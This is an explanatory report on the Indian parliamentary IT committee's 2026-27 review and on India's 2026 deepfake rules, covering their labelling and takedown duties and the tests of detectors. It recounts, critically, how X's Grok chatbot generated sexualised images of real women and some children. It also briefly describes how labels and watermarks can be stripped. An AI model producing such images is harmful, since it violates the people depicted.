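# The Indian parliamentary IT committee's 2026-27 review of AI safety, deepfakes and digital regulation

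## What did the committee announce in October 2026, and what powers does it have?

India's Parliament does much of its scrutiny of the government through standing committees, permanent cross-party groups that each oversee a few ministries. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology oversees the ministries responsible for the internet, telephones, the post and broadcasting. It has 31 seats, 21 for members of the Lok Sabha (the lower house) and 10 for members of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house). An official bulletin on 28 October 2026 listed 17 subjects the committee had selected to review during 2026-27, including social media regulation, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), deepfakes, cybersecurity and semiconductors.

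The committee's choice of subjects determines what ministry officials, and probably some technology companies, will have to answer questions about. It does not change any law or oblige the government to act, and the committee may well end the year without reporting on every subject it chose.

### The subjects on the list

The news agency PTI reported the bulletin the same evening. Rediff's *India's IT Committee To Review AI Safety, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026) carries PTI's account under a set of key points, which cover only some of the 17 items.

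Social media regulation is the first of these subjects. Rediff links it to widely reported cases of age-inappropriate content, circulating child sexual abuse material, and alleged censorship. A platform that removes more material faster will catch more abuse, but it will also give more people grounds to say it silenced them. A committee that wants to answer all these complaints therefore has to address how platforms decide what to remove, as well as how quickly they act.

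On AI, the committee will examine how India regulates synthetically generated information (SGI), the term in Indian rules for AI-made or AI-altered content, which includes deepfakes. It will also look at safety controls for AI, ethical standards, and "guardrails" for AI development. This wording is broad enough to let the committee choose which aspects of AI safety to examine. "AI safety" can mean keeping a chatbot from giving a teenager dangerous advice, testing a hiring tool for bias, or making sure that developers can still control a very capable system. Each of these would call for different witnesses.

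The list also includes cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, had issued a "critical" advisory on AI agents and AI-assisted attacks. The remaining highlights concern physical infrastructure: the semiconductor ecosystem, cloud and data centre infrastructure, high-performance and quantum computing, and electronic waste management.

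The highlights cover at most eight or nine of the 17 subjects. All of these fall within or close to the remit of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which makes India's internet rules and runs its AI programmes. The committee also oversees telecommunications, posts and broadcasting, which the highlights don't mention, so some of the other subjects may well concern those areas.

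Another committee, the Standing Committee on Finance, had also put AI in the financial sector on its list of 46 subjects four days earlier, as IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026) reported.

### Who sits on the committee, and what it watches

Parliament has 24 standing committees of this kind, whose members serve for one year. The Speaker of the Lok Sabha and the Chairman of the Rajya Sabha then reconstitute them, usually with many of the same people. According to Webindia123's *Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted* (2026), the current committees date from 26 September 2026, and a Lok Sabha bulletin of 3 October named their chairs. Several committees still had vacancies then.

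Nishikant Dubey remains chair, as Business Standard's *Trinamool Congress loses chairpersonship of 2 key Parliamentary panels* (2026) also reported. He is a Lok Sabha member from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the national government, and has chaired the committee since September 2024. He sets the pace of the review and belongs to the same party as the ministers whose departments the committee will question. Members of the Congress, the largest opposition party, chair other committees, including those on external affairs and agriculture, and members of the DMK, a regional opposition party, chair two more.

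The committee's membership below the chair changes slowly, and its published lists for 2024-25 and 2025-26 have 28 names in common. Over that year the committee lost Mahua Moitra, an outspoken opposition member whose seat was then left vacant, and two Rajya Sabha members, the film composer Ilaiyaraaja and the screenwriter V. Vijayendra Prasad. Two other Rajya Sabha members replaced Ilaiyaraaja and Prasad. One of them, Sujeet Kumar, now chairs the committee on personnel, law and justice, so he has presumably left the IT committee. Ministers may not serve on standing committees, which leaves the work to backbenchers and the opposition.

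The committee's remit covers three ministries, and PRS Legislative Research's *Committee on Information Technology* sets it out. (PRS is a research organisation in New Delhi that tracks Parliament's work.) They are:

- the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which deals with television, films, news media and streaming services;
- MeitY, which in the description that the committee's March 2026 budget report gives of it both formulates and implements national policy in its field;
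- the Ministry of Communications, with its separate departments for posts and for telecommunications.

The committee has to divide its time between AI and a range of other subjects, as a month of its work in the summer of 2026 shows. ANI's *Make in India* (2026) reported that the committee reviewed Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster, on 17 June. It also examined net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and discussed how to advance the government's programme to expand domestic manufacturing.

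The press often calls the committee "the IT committee" or "the Standing Committee on Information Technology". The latter was also its name in official records until mid-2021.

### How a review runs

The committee's most recent full inquiry into AI shows how a review normally proceeds. The introduction to its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), lists every hearing.

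| Date | What the committee did |
| --- | --- |
| 9 January 2025 | Heard officials from MeitY |
| 5 March 2025 | Heard MeitY again, with the renewable energy ministry and the departments for financial services and revenue |
| 26 June 2025 | Heard MeitY with the home, defence and power ministries and the state defence research organisation |
| 5 January 2026 | Heard MeitY with officials for telecommunications, tourism, culture, legal affairs, agriculture and sports |
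| 27 January 2026 | Heard MeitY with twelve other bodies, from the aviation regulator to the tax boards and the Central Bureau of Investigation |
| 27 March 2026 | Considered and adopted the report |
| 30 March 2026 | Presented it to the Lok Sabha and laid it in the Rajya Sabha |

The inquiry took almost fifteen months from the first hearing to publication. The 2024-25 committee began it, and when its term ended, the 2025-26 committee selected the subject again and continued with the evidence already collected. Long inquiries usually continue this way from one year's committee to the next.

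Every review starts with Memorandum No. 1, a proposed list of subjects. The committee discusses it at one of the first sittings of its year, and a list of subjects is then published. These discussions took place on 17 October 2022, 21 September 2023 and 7 October 2024.

Next, the committee's staff, who belong to the Lok Sabha's secretariat, send written questions to a ministry, which replies in writing, often at length. Officials then appear in person to give oral evidence. The committee usually calls the responsible ministry first and on its own, for a session listed on the agenda as a briefing, and brings in other departments, companies or associations afterwards.

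The secretariat then drafts a report in two parts. Part I sets out the evidence, much of it the ministry's own answers, printed at length after a line giving the committee's question. Part II contains the observations and recommendations, in bold type. The difference matters when quoting these reports, because a statement in Part I is often only what a ministry told the committee. In Part I of the AI report, for example, nobody seems to have checked two passages on AI's expected contribution to the economy against each other. The first gives the contribution as $967 billion by 2035 and calls this 10 per cent of a $5 trillion target for national output, when it would be 19 per cent. The second, a ministry answer a few pages later, gives the same 10 per cent next to a figure of $450–500 billion by 2025. The arithmetic works there, but by March 2026 that date had already passed.

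Members consider the draft report at a sitting and adopt it, with or without changes. The committee works by broad consensus, and a member who disagrees can attach a note of dissent. The chair then presents the report to the Lok Sabha, and a member lays a copy in the Rajya Sabha. Neither house has to debate the report or vote on it.

After the committee reports, a ministry normally has three months to say what it has done about each recommendation. The committee reviews the replies and writes an action-taken report, which sorts its recommendations into four groups: those the government has accepted, those the committee will not pursue in view of the reply, those it repeats because it finds the reply unsatisfactory, and those that have received only an interim reply.

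The committee completed the cycle quickly for MeitY's 2025-26 budget. It heard the ministry on 14 February 2025, considered its draft report on 18 March, and issued *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2025) in August. Dubey presented that follow-up together with four other reports, according to Lok Sabha's *Presentation of 16th to 20th Reports of the Standing Committee*.

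If the committee repeats a recommendation or comments on a reply, the government answers again, and the chair lays that final answer before the house as a statement. Lok Sabha's *Statements of Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology* records one such statement on the Department of Posts' budget for 2024-25. It set out what the government had done about the first chapter of the committee's twelfth report, which had reviewed the government's response to the second report. The committee heard the department's officials in October 2024 and considered its draft report that December. It was due to take up the follow-up in June 2025, according to a notice reported by Storyboard18, a trade news site. The final statement came in the term that began in September 2025. So a review of one department's annual budget, which is among the most routine work a committee does, took most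 of a year or longer from the hearing to the final statement.

### How much time there is for 17 subjects

The sitting numbers in the AI report give a rough estimate of the committee's capacity, about two sittings a month. The committee had reached its twentieth sitting of 2024-25 by 26 June, nine months into its year, and its eleventh of 2025-26 by 27 March, after six months.

Many of the committee's meetings go to other business. Each spring it has to examine the "demands for grants", or ministries' spending requests to Parliament, for MeitY, information and broadcasting, posts and telecommunications. It also has to adopt reports and follow-up reports. PRS lists twelve days on which the committee met between October 2024 and the middle of March 2025. On four it heard officials about budgets, on three it selected subjects or adopted drafts, and on five it took evidence on its chosen subjects: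 fake news, streaming platforms, AI, and (twice) the laws that govern the media. These proportions are still a useful guide, although the PRS list omits the AI hearing of 5 March and the season was unusually heavy because the 2024 general election had pushed one year's budget hearings into the autumn.

The AI inquiry took five evidence sittings. Seventeen inquiries on that scale would take 85 sittings, which would occupy the committee for more than three years even if it did nothing else. Some subjects will therefore get one or two hearings, some will wait for the next committee to select them again, and some may get no hearing. The committee can save time by combining subjects. Social media, deepfakes and AI safety share several witnesses, so one sitting with MeitY and the large platforms could cover all three, though the questions on each would be shallower.

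### The first sittings of the new year

The new committee met on 14 October 2026 to consider Memorandum No. 1. PRS Legislative Research's *parliament committees*, a running table of committee business, lists this as the committee's only sitting between 12 and 22 October. So the selection took place two weeks before the bulletin made it public, and the committee had not begun hearing witnesses by 22 October.

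Some committees moved faster than the IT committee. The water resources committee took a briefing from two ministries on the day it settled its subjects, and the finance committee was already hearing officials on a bill by 15 October. The difference means little, because in 2024, too, the IT committee's first hearings after selecting its subjects were on budgets, and it turned to those subjects only in late November.

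The members who stayed on have some experience with social media regulation, at least, because they held a hearing with the large platforms on "Social and Digital Platforms and their Regulation" on 3 August 2026, in the last weeks of the previous term.

### What the committee can demand

The Lok Sabha's Rules of Procedure let a committee send for persons, papers and records, so it can call any official of the ministries it oversees, and officials of other ministries where the subject requires it, as the AI inquiry's long witness list shows. It can also call private companies. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent representatives in 2021, and in May 2023 the committee invited Netflix, Amazon Prime Video and other streaming services over two sittings.

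The August 2026 hearing shows how the committee questions companies. Hindustan Times' *Parliament panel summons Meta, X, Google, Snapchat over digital safety* (2026) reported the summons a few hours before the sitting. ANI's *Meta Questioned Over PM Post Removal, Cyber Fraud* (2026) reported that members questioned Meta about the temporary removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Facebook posts, and about fraud, deepfakes and child safety. Members asked for detailed written replies where the answers did not satisfy them. ANI attributed its account to unnamed sources, which is normal because committees hear evidence in private. The public learns what witnesses said from leaks on the day and from the committee's report months later.

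The committee's access to evidence is limited. The government may withhold a document if it considers that disclosure would harm the safety or interests of the state. That exception could matter a good deal for cybersecurity and for military or police uses of AI. If a witness argues that a question or a document is irrelevant, the Speaker decides. A person who defies a summons risks proceedings for contempt of the house, but the committee cannot impose a penalty itself and has to take the matter to the Speaker or the house.

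The rules also keep standing committees out of the day-to-day administration of ministries. A committee can ask whether India's system for taking down deepfakes works, but it is not supposed to ask MeitY to take down a particular one. The distinction is not always clear, and much of the August hearing was about a single post.

Under parliamentary rules, the committee's reports have persuasive value and count as considered advice, but no one has to follow them. The committee cannot amend a rule, fine a platform, block a website, license an AI model or cut a ministry's budget. MeitY writes the rules and issues blocking orders, the courts decide who is liable, and Parliament as a whole passes laws and votes money. If the committee recommends mandatory safety tests for AI systems, the government can reject the recommendation by saying in its reply that it disagrees.

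Whatever influence the committee has comes from persistence. The same officials appear before the same members several times a year. They must answer every recommendation in writing, and the committee can publish a poor answer alongside its criticism. Ministers are also supposed to tell the house, within six months of a report, how far they have carried out its recommendations. A favourable report helps a ministry justify action it would have taken anyway, but the procedure can do no more than embarrass a ministry that does not want to act.

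### The internet law that the review will touch

Several of the subjects depend on one law, the Information Technology Act, 2000. Parliament passed it mainly to give electronic records and signatures legal standing, and later amendments made it India's general internet law. It defines computer crimes, lets the central government order online content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order, and provides the legal basis for CERT-In.

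The Act also deals with "intermediaries", meaning services that carry or host other people's content, including telephone companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and social media platforms. Section 79 gives intermediaries "safe harbour", which means they are not held liable for what their users post. If someone uploads a defamatory video, the victim can sue the uploader but generally not the platform.

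The protection applies only if the intermediary did not start the transmission, choose who receives it, select or alter the content, or conspire in or encourage an unlawful act. The intermediary must also exercise "due diligence" as the government defines it, and take unlawful material down promptly once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a notice from the government. Without that reading, any user's complaint might have forced a platform to choose between deleting a post and risking a lawsuit.

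That last condition gives MeitY power over platforms, because the ministry spells out due diligence in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules). The rules require every intermediary to publish terms of use that forbid certain kinds of content and to name an officer who handles complaints. Social media platforms with more than 50 lakh (5 million) registered users in India must also, among other things, appoint a compliance officer who lives in the country and publish monthly compliance reports. MeitY has amended the rules several times, and they now cover SGI.

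An intermediary that breaks the IT Rules can lose its safe harbour, which means that a person or a prosecutor can bring a case against it over a user's content. A court would still have to find that the platform had broken some other law, such as one on defamation or obscenity, before holding it liable. Most companies with hundreds of millions of users nonetheless prefer to comply because the legal risk is so large.

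How quickly the committee's recommendations could take effect depends partly on whether they need a bill. MeitY can change the IT Rules by publishing a notification and laying it before Parliament, but changing section 79 requires a bill. If the ministry agreed to a shorter deadline for removing deepfakes, for example, it could become binding within months. Rewriting safe harbour for the AI era would have to wait for the government to draft a bill and find parliamentary time for it.

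The category of intermediary also suits generative AI badly. A chatbot composes its own answers, whereas a video site hosts clips that other people made, and it is hard to say that a company whose model wrote a passage did not "select" the content. On a strict reading, such a company gets no safe harbour for what its model produces, though a looser reading would treat the user who wrote the prompt as the author. The Act, most of which dates from 2000, does not settle the point, and India has no separate statute on AI. It does have a non-binding national framework, the AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025.

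The IT Rules are also split between two ministries that the committee oversees. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers the second half, the ethics code for digital news and streaming services. This helps the committee, because it can question both ministries together about the same rules.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's main public effort on AI is the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme that the Union Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. (A crore is 10 million, and the total was worth about $1.25 billion at the time.) When the committee asked MeitY for a roadmap of investment in AI, the ministry listed the Mission's seven "pillars" and the allocation for each.

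| Pillar | What it is for | Rs crore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute capacity | Infrastructure with 10,000 or more graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built large models trained on data about India | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI start-ups at all stages | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | More graduates and doctorates in AI, and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 |
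| Application Development | AI tools for public problems such as health and farming | 689.05 |
| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data in a form that AI developers can use | 199.55 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks for responsible AI | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

The Mission overlaps with several of the committee's 17 subjects. Its largest pillar depends on chips, data centres and high-performance computing, which are all on the committee's list. The Mission also houses the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a government-backed network for AI safety research.

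Compute gets 44 per cent of the programme's money. The safety pillar gets about 0.2 per cent, and overheads and contingency get five times as much as safety. Some of the gap between compute and safety is natural, because a checklist costs less than processors and testing a model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it. These figures are also the allocations from the start of the programme, not what MeitY has spent. But since the committee has put AI safety controls on its list, it could begin by asking the ministry whether Rs 20.46 crore over five years, about Rs 4 crore a year, is enough to pay for them.

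## What do India's deepfake rules require, and do they work?

India controls deepfakes mainly through amendments to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. Companies that offer AI tools must block unlawful fakes and label the lawful ones. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. Every intermediary now has three hours to obey a takedown order, down from 36.

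The shorter deadlines probably help once somebody has noticed a fake and reported it through the right channel. Labelling looks much weaker because it depends on technology that did badly in independent tests in 2025 and on declarations that anyone who means to deceive will falsify.

### From the draft to the final rules

MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025 that defined SGI as any information created or altered by computer so that it reasonably appeared authentic. This definition was broad enough to include text. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the draft also required a label covering at least 10 per cent of a picture or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip, which would be six minutes of an hour-long podcast with a synthetic voice.

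The ministry then took comments, including a submission on 6 November from WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video. MeitY published the final text, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), on 10 February and gave companies ten days to comply. *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, gives the aim as curbing deepfakes and misinformation online, the same aim as the draft's. But MeitY had dropped the 10 per cent requirement, limited the definition to sound and pictures, and added exceptions for ordinary editing.

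The ministry seems to have finished the rules somewhat hastily. On 26 February it issued *Corrigenda* (2026), because parts of the rules cited only India's code of criminal procedure when they should also have cited the penal code.

### What counts as synthetic

SGI is audio, a picture or a video that someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer, and that looks real and shows a person or event in a way that people would probably take for the real thing. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a convincing fake made by hand in a photo editor counts. A cartoon of a minister doesn't count, because nobody would mistake it for footage. The definition also leaves out text, such as an invented quotation typed into a post. However, Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that the junior IT minister,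 Jitin Prasada, included synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to the Lok Sabha in August.

The rules exempt:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the meaning of the original;
- good-faith preparation of documents, slides, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical or illustrative content, unless the result is a false document or record;
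- software used only to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, if it leaves every material part of the original alone.

According to MeitY's FAQ, which an unofficial site reproduces as *IT Act & Rules*, the definition covers cloned voices, realistic reconstructions of events, and images of a person at an event that never happened. It does not cover cropping, subtitles, or the blurring of faces or number plates.

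The exception for editing depends on whether the edit changes the material's meaning, whatever the technique. Slowing down a clip is routine, but the exception doesn't apply if the slower version makes a politician sound drunk. Dubbing is harder to classify because MeitY exempts translation but treats a cloned voice as synthetic, and a campaign that translates a speech into Tamil in the candidate's own cloned voice is doing both. The safe choice for the campaign is to label the video.

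### What toolmakers and platforms must do

A new rule, 3(3), requires any intermediary whose service can make or share SGI to take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful SGI. The rule lists sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images published without consent, obscene material, false documents, and content about obtaining explosives or weapons. It also lists false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive, a category that covers most political deepfakes.

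All other SGI needs a label that viewers will easily notice, or a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. "To the extent technically feasible", the company must also embed permanent metadata, which is information stored in the file that viewers do not normally see. The metadata must include a unique identifier for the service that made the file. It does not have to name the user, but investigators can use it to find out which company to ask. The company may not let users remove any of this, and MeitY says in its answers that companies cannot offer buttons such as "remove watermark" or "export without metadata".

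Rule 4(1A) also requires social media platforms with more than 50 lakh users to do three things before a post appears: ask the user whether the content is SGI, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if either the answer or the check indicates that it is. An explanatory note calls for "reasonable and proportionate" checks, but the same sentence also directs platforms to ensure that no SGI goes up without a declaration or label. No detector can guarantee that, so a platform that made a reasonable effort and still missed a fake could argue that it had complied, and a prosecutor could use the same sentence to dispute this.

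The amendments also shortened every main deadline for removing content and answering complaints:

| What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court order, or a written notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, from the person shown or someone acting for them | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another user's request to remove content that the rules forbid | 72 hours | 36 hours |
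| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

These limits apply to real footage as well as synthetic content. A platform has three hours to act on a notice about an authentic video that an official considers unlawful.

A company that breaks the rules risks losing its safe harbour. A large platform is deemed to have failed due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that breached the rules. A platform should therefore keep its protection if its detector misses something despite an honest effort, but would lose it by ignoring a notice. MeitY's amendments also remove the worry that filtering could count as selecting content under section 79. They state that a platform keeps its protection when it takes content down under the rules, including with automated tools.

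It is less certain that the makers of AI tools are intermediaries. On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). If a company's video generator is an intermediary, rule 3(3) requires the company to block, label and embed. If it is not, the rule does not apply, but the company also has no safe harbour, and a victim could try to sue it directly for what its product made.

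### A faked video of a candidate, hour by hour

Suppose that, a week before a state election, someone uses an AI video tool to make a candidate appear to admit to buying votes.

At 8:00, someone asks an AI tool for a video of a real person making a false confession. The company that runs the tool should already have warned users that misuse can be punished under several laws, including the Representation of the People Act, the main election statute. Its filters should refuse the request because the video is likely to deceive. If they miss it, the tool should still add a label and an identifier. The maker can then record the video off a screen with another device and crop out the label, which leaves a new file with none of the original metadata. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer doesn't need to do this, because no company is there to warn users, filter requests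 or add labels.

At 9:00, the platform asks the uploader whether the video is synthetic, and the uploader answers no. The platform must check that answer before publishing. Because the metadata is gone, it has to rely on a detector that analyses the picture and sound. If the detector flags the video, a label may not be enough, because the duty to label covers only synthetically generated information (SGI) that the rules allow, and they may prohibit this video. The platform could argue that a clearly labelled fake deceives nobody, but the rules don't settle whether that argument works. In this example, the detector misses the video, which goes live within minutes.

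At 10:00, the candidate's staff find the video and report it as impersonation. Because they are acting for the person shown, the platform has two hours, until noon. If a voter reported the same video at the same time, the platform would have 36 hours, until 22:00 the next day.

The candidate also goes to the police. The local station cannot issue a notice to the platform, because police notices must come from an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General whom the government has specially authorised. If such an officer signs one by 11:00, the platform must comply by 14:00. Under the old limits, the deadlines would have been the next day, at 10:00 for the candidate's complaint and 23:00 for the police notice.

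If the video is still up at 14:00, the platform has failed in its due diligence, and the candidate can take both it and the uploader to court. If the platform has removed the video, it may also have to suspend the account while keeping the evidence. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, it may also have to identify the user to the victim where other law requires that. Large platforms must then use technical means to catch copies, but the rule refers to content exactly identical to what they removed on an official's or a court's order, so a cropped or mirrored copy might need a new notice.

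The Election Commission has its own rules for parties and candidates. In October 2025 it told them to label synthetic campaign material and to remove misleading fakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them. It kept the 10 per cent label requirement that MeitY later dropped, so a party that meets MeitY's standard can still fall short of the Commission's.

The three-hour limit starts only when the notice arrives. In this example, the video has already had two hours to spread by then, even with an attentive campaign and a senior officer who signs within the hour. A candidate for a village council is unlikely to have either.

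### Grok, January 2026

A month before the rules were final, MeitY had to deal with fakes made with a platform's own tool. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the site's built-in AI chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies, and some of the pictures showed children.

Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha who then sat on the committee, complained to the IT minister. On 2 January MeitY gave X 72 hours to remove the unlawful images, review how Grok worked and report back. The ministry found X's first reply inadequate and asked for more. By 11 January, officials had told reporters that X had admitted its failings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

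Those figures are small compared with an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It calculated from a random sample of 20,000 that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is worldwide and includes many images that are legal in India, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they do suggest that removing images one at a time could not have kept up with Grok's output, and that the change to the tool mattered more.

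MeitY managed all this under the older rules, by threatening X's safe harbour. The February amendments add an explicit duty to stop such images from being made. If the Grok episode were repeated, the ministry could ask whether X had taken reasonable technical measures to prevent the images, without having to argue about individual posts. This duty is probably the most useful part of the amendments, and it works best against large companies that have staff and revenue in India to lose.

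### Do the labels survive, and do detectors work?

Much of the labelling system assumes that tools will attach metadata recording a file's history, that platforms will read it, and that viewers will then see a notice. Two tests by journalists in October 2025 found that this process usually failed.

*The Washington Post* made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches provenance data under an industry standard called Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice of the video's origin, and it did so in the description, where few people look. In a larger test, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30 per cent of them. Several of these companies had publicly promised to label such content, and neither publication tried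 to hide that its posts were AI-made.

Both tests predate the Indian rules, and platforms may do better now that the law requires it. Repeating the tests on Indian accounts would be inexpensive, and the committee could ask MeitY to do so. But the tests covered easy cases, and platforms are likely to do worse against people who deliberately remove the evidence. Some tools also hide a watermark in the image itself, which survives a screenshot better than metadata does. *UnMarker*, by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner (2025), presents an attack that doesn't require knowing how a given watermark works. After the attack, the best detection rate for any watermark of the sturdier type was 43 per cent.

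When both metadata and watermark are gone, a platform has to judge from the content itself whether it is fake. Detectors do this well in laboratory tests but much less well on material circulating online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected about 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had shared online in 2024, in 52 languages. They tested leading open-source detectors using AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items. Compared with older benchmarks, AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

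Even a good detector makes many mistakes at scale. In a hypothetical and generous case, a platform receives 1 million videos a day, 1 per cent of them synthetic, and its detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both real and synthetic videos. It will catch 9,500 fakes and miss 500, but it will also flag 49,500 genuine videos, so about five out of every six flags will be wrong. A wrong label on footage of police violence could discredit real evidence, and the rules provide no separate or faster appeal against a mistaken label.

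The government is funding Indian deepfake detectors. It has approved 13 responsible-AI projects, including tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak and a system for spotting cloned voices in real time, according to an official statement reported in IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026). The statement also counted 6,650 cybersecurity workshops with more than 11.37 lakh (1.137 million) participants. These figures measure effort, and judging the detectors would require their error rates on new material in Indian languages. Funding may also limit the projects, since dividing the IndiaAI Mission's entire safety budget among all 13 would give each about Rs 1.6 crore.

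### What the committee recommended in 2025

The committee had already examined the subject in an inquiry into fake news. It adopted its *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (2025) on 9 September 2025, six weeks before MeitY published the draft rules, and the report reached Parliament that December. The inquiry was mostly about the news media. The committee heard from the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, broadcasters, newspapers and the Editors Guild of India, and took MeitY's views in writing. No social media company is among the witnesses it thanked.

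A representative of the News Broadcasters and Digital Association, a trade body for television news, told committee members that fake videos showed him selling diabetes medicine, and that others used the faces of well-known businessmen to sell an investment scheme. A relative of his had believed one and asked him how to invest. He said the law at the time required platforms to remove such videos within about 36 hours, but when the association reported 15 or 20, platforms took down two or three. Experts it hired traced most of the videos to Guatemala. He had gone to the Delhi High Court, but after three months of hearings, new fakes were still reaching people.

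He had a stake in the issue, and his numbers were rough. But if they were even approximately right, platforms were ignoring most complaints under the old deadline, and a shorter deadline won't change that unless someone enforces it.

The committee suggested that ministries work together to explore the feasibility of licensing "AI content creators" and labelling AI-generated content. Headlines tended to omit the word "feasibility". Telangana Today's *Parliament panel urges legal framework to curb AI-generated fake news* (2025) lists licensing in its summary among the solutions the committee urged, though the PTI story underneath uses the more cautious wording. The committee also thought that AI could flag suspicious content but that people should make the final judgement.

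Licensing is the weakest idea in the report. A licence would give investigators a name to look up, but the requirement would apply to anyone with a phone, since ordinary editing apps now generate pictures and voices. The state would also decide who may publish a form of expression. The people making medicine advertisements in Guatemala would not apply for a licence, so the requirement would fall mostly on those who already label their work honestly.

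PRS Legislative Research's summary of the report, also titled *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News*, lists the committee's other recommendations, which went well beyond AI. The committee wanted a legal definition of fake news, although several witnesses had told it that a precise definition was impossible. It asked for fact-checkers and an ombudsman in every media organisation, larger fines for platforms that reoffend, openness about algorithms, and an independent regulator. It also asked MeitY for concrete solutions on safe harbour because, according to ThePrint, members were concerned that platforms have immunity while their algorithms spread false stories.

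### Why the committee still called the rules a draft

In its August 2026 action-taken report on fake news, the committee welcomed MeitY's "draft amendments" on synthetic content, hoped they would soon become law and urged the government to bring them before Parliament, The Week reported. By then platforms had been subject to the rules for almost six months. The committee's March 2026 report on AI had used the same outdated description.

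The most likely explanation is the committee's procedure. The Speaker received the fake-news report on 4 October 2025. Ministries usually have three months to reply, so MeitY would have been writing its answer around New Year, when the rules were still only a draft. The committee printed and assessed that answer in its action-taken report months later, apparently without anyone checking whether it was still true. The March report fits this explanation too, because the committee heard its last witnesses for it on 27 January, two weeks before MeitY published the final rules.

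Another draft, which MeitY had released in the spring, was in circulation by August. It doesn't explain the wording, because the changes The Week lists from MeitY's reply were all in the February rules: a definition of SGI, compulsory labels, metadata, and checks by large platforms.

Newspapers made the same mistake. On 6 August Prasada told the Lok Sabha that intermediaries "are now required" to remove unlawful content within three hours, and IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported this as settled law. That afternoon The New Indian Express's *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) called it a proposal open for consultation. The same article embedded a post in which ANI said the limit had already changed.

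Because the committee mistakenly believed the rules were still to come, it had no reason to ask how they were working, even though August would have been a good time to do so.

It is hard to say how much of the fake-news report the government has taken up, because The Week gives no count of accepted recommendations. Labelling is now compulsory by law, but MeitY already had a nine-member panel studying deepfakes when the committee reported, so it may well have required labelling anyway. The February rules contain no licensing scheme. MeitY's reply on licensing was that the law defines offences in the same way whether a person or an AI system made the content, which seems to have been a refusal. The wording of section 79 has not changed.

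### Free speech, the courts and the next amendments

Most objections concern the three-hour limit. On the day it took effect, Bordoloi (2026) asked in *The 3-Hour Countdown* whether it would make the internet safer or end digital freedom. The worry is that three hours is too short for a person to judge whether a video is a malicious fake, a parody or a true recording that embarrasses someone. Platforms may then leave more decisions to software, and Singh (2026) warns in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that this could remove lawful satire and political comment along with the fakes. Smaller companies would have the most trouble because they can't staff a legal desk overnight.

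The incentives support this worry, because the amendments let a platform keep its safe harbour when it removes a lawful post, but it may lose that protection if it leaves an unlawful one up.

Officials answer that the earlier 36-hour limit was useless against content that spreads in minutes. They have a point, especially about intimate images, where the harm is immediate and there is rarely a public interest in keeping the picture up. Their argument is weaker for political speech in the last days of a campaign, when a wrongly removed video may not be restored before the vote. The three-hour limit applies to every kind of unlawful content. A better rule would keep that deadline for sexual content and impersonation but allow more time, or a quick independent check, when the complaint comes from a politician or the government.

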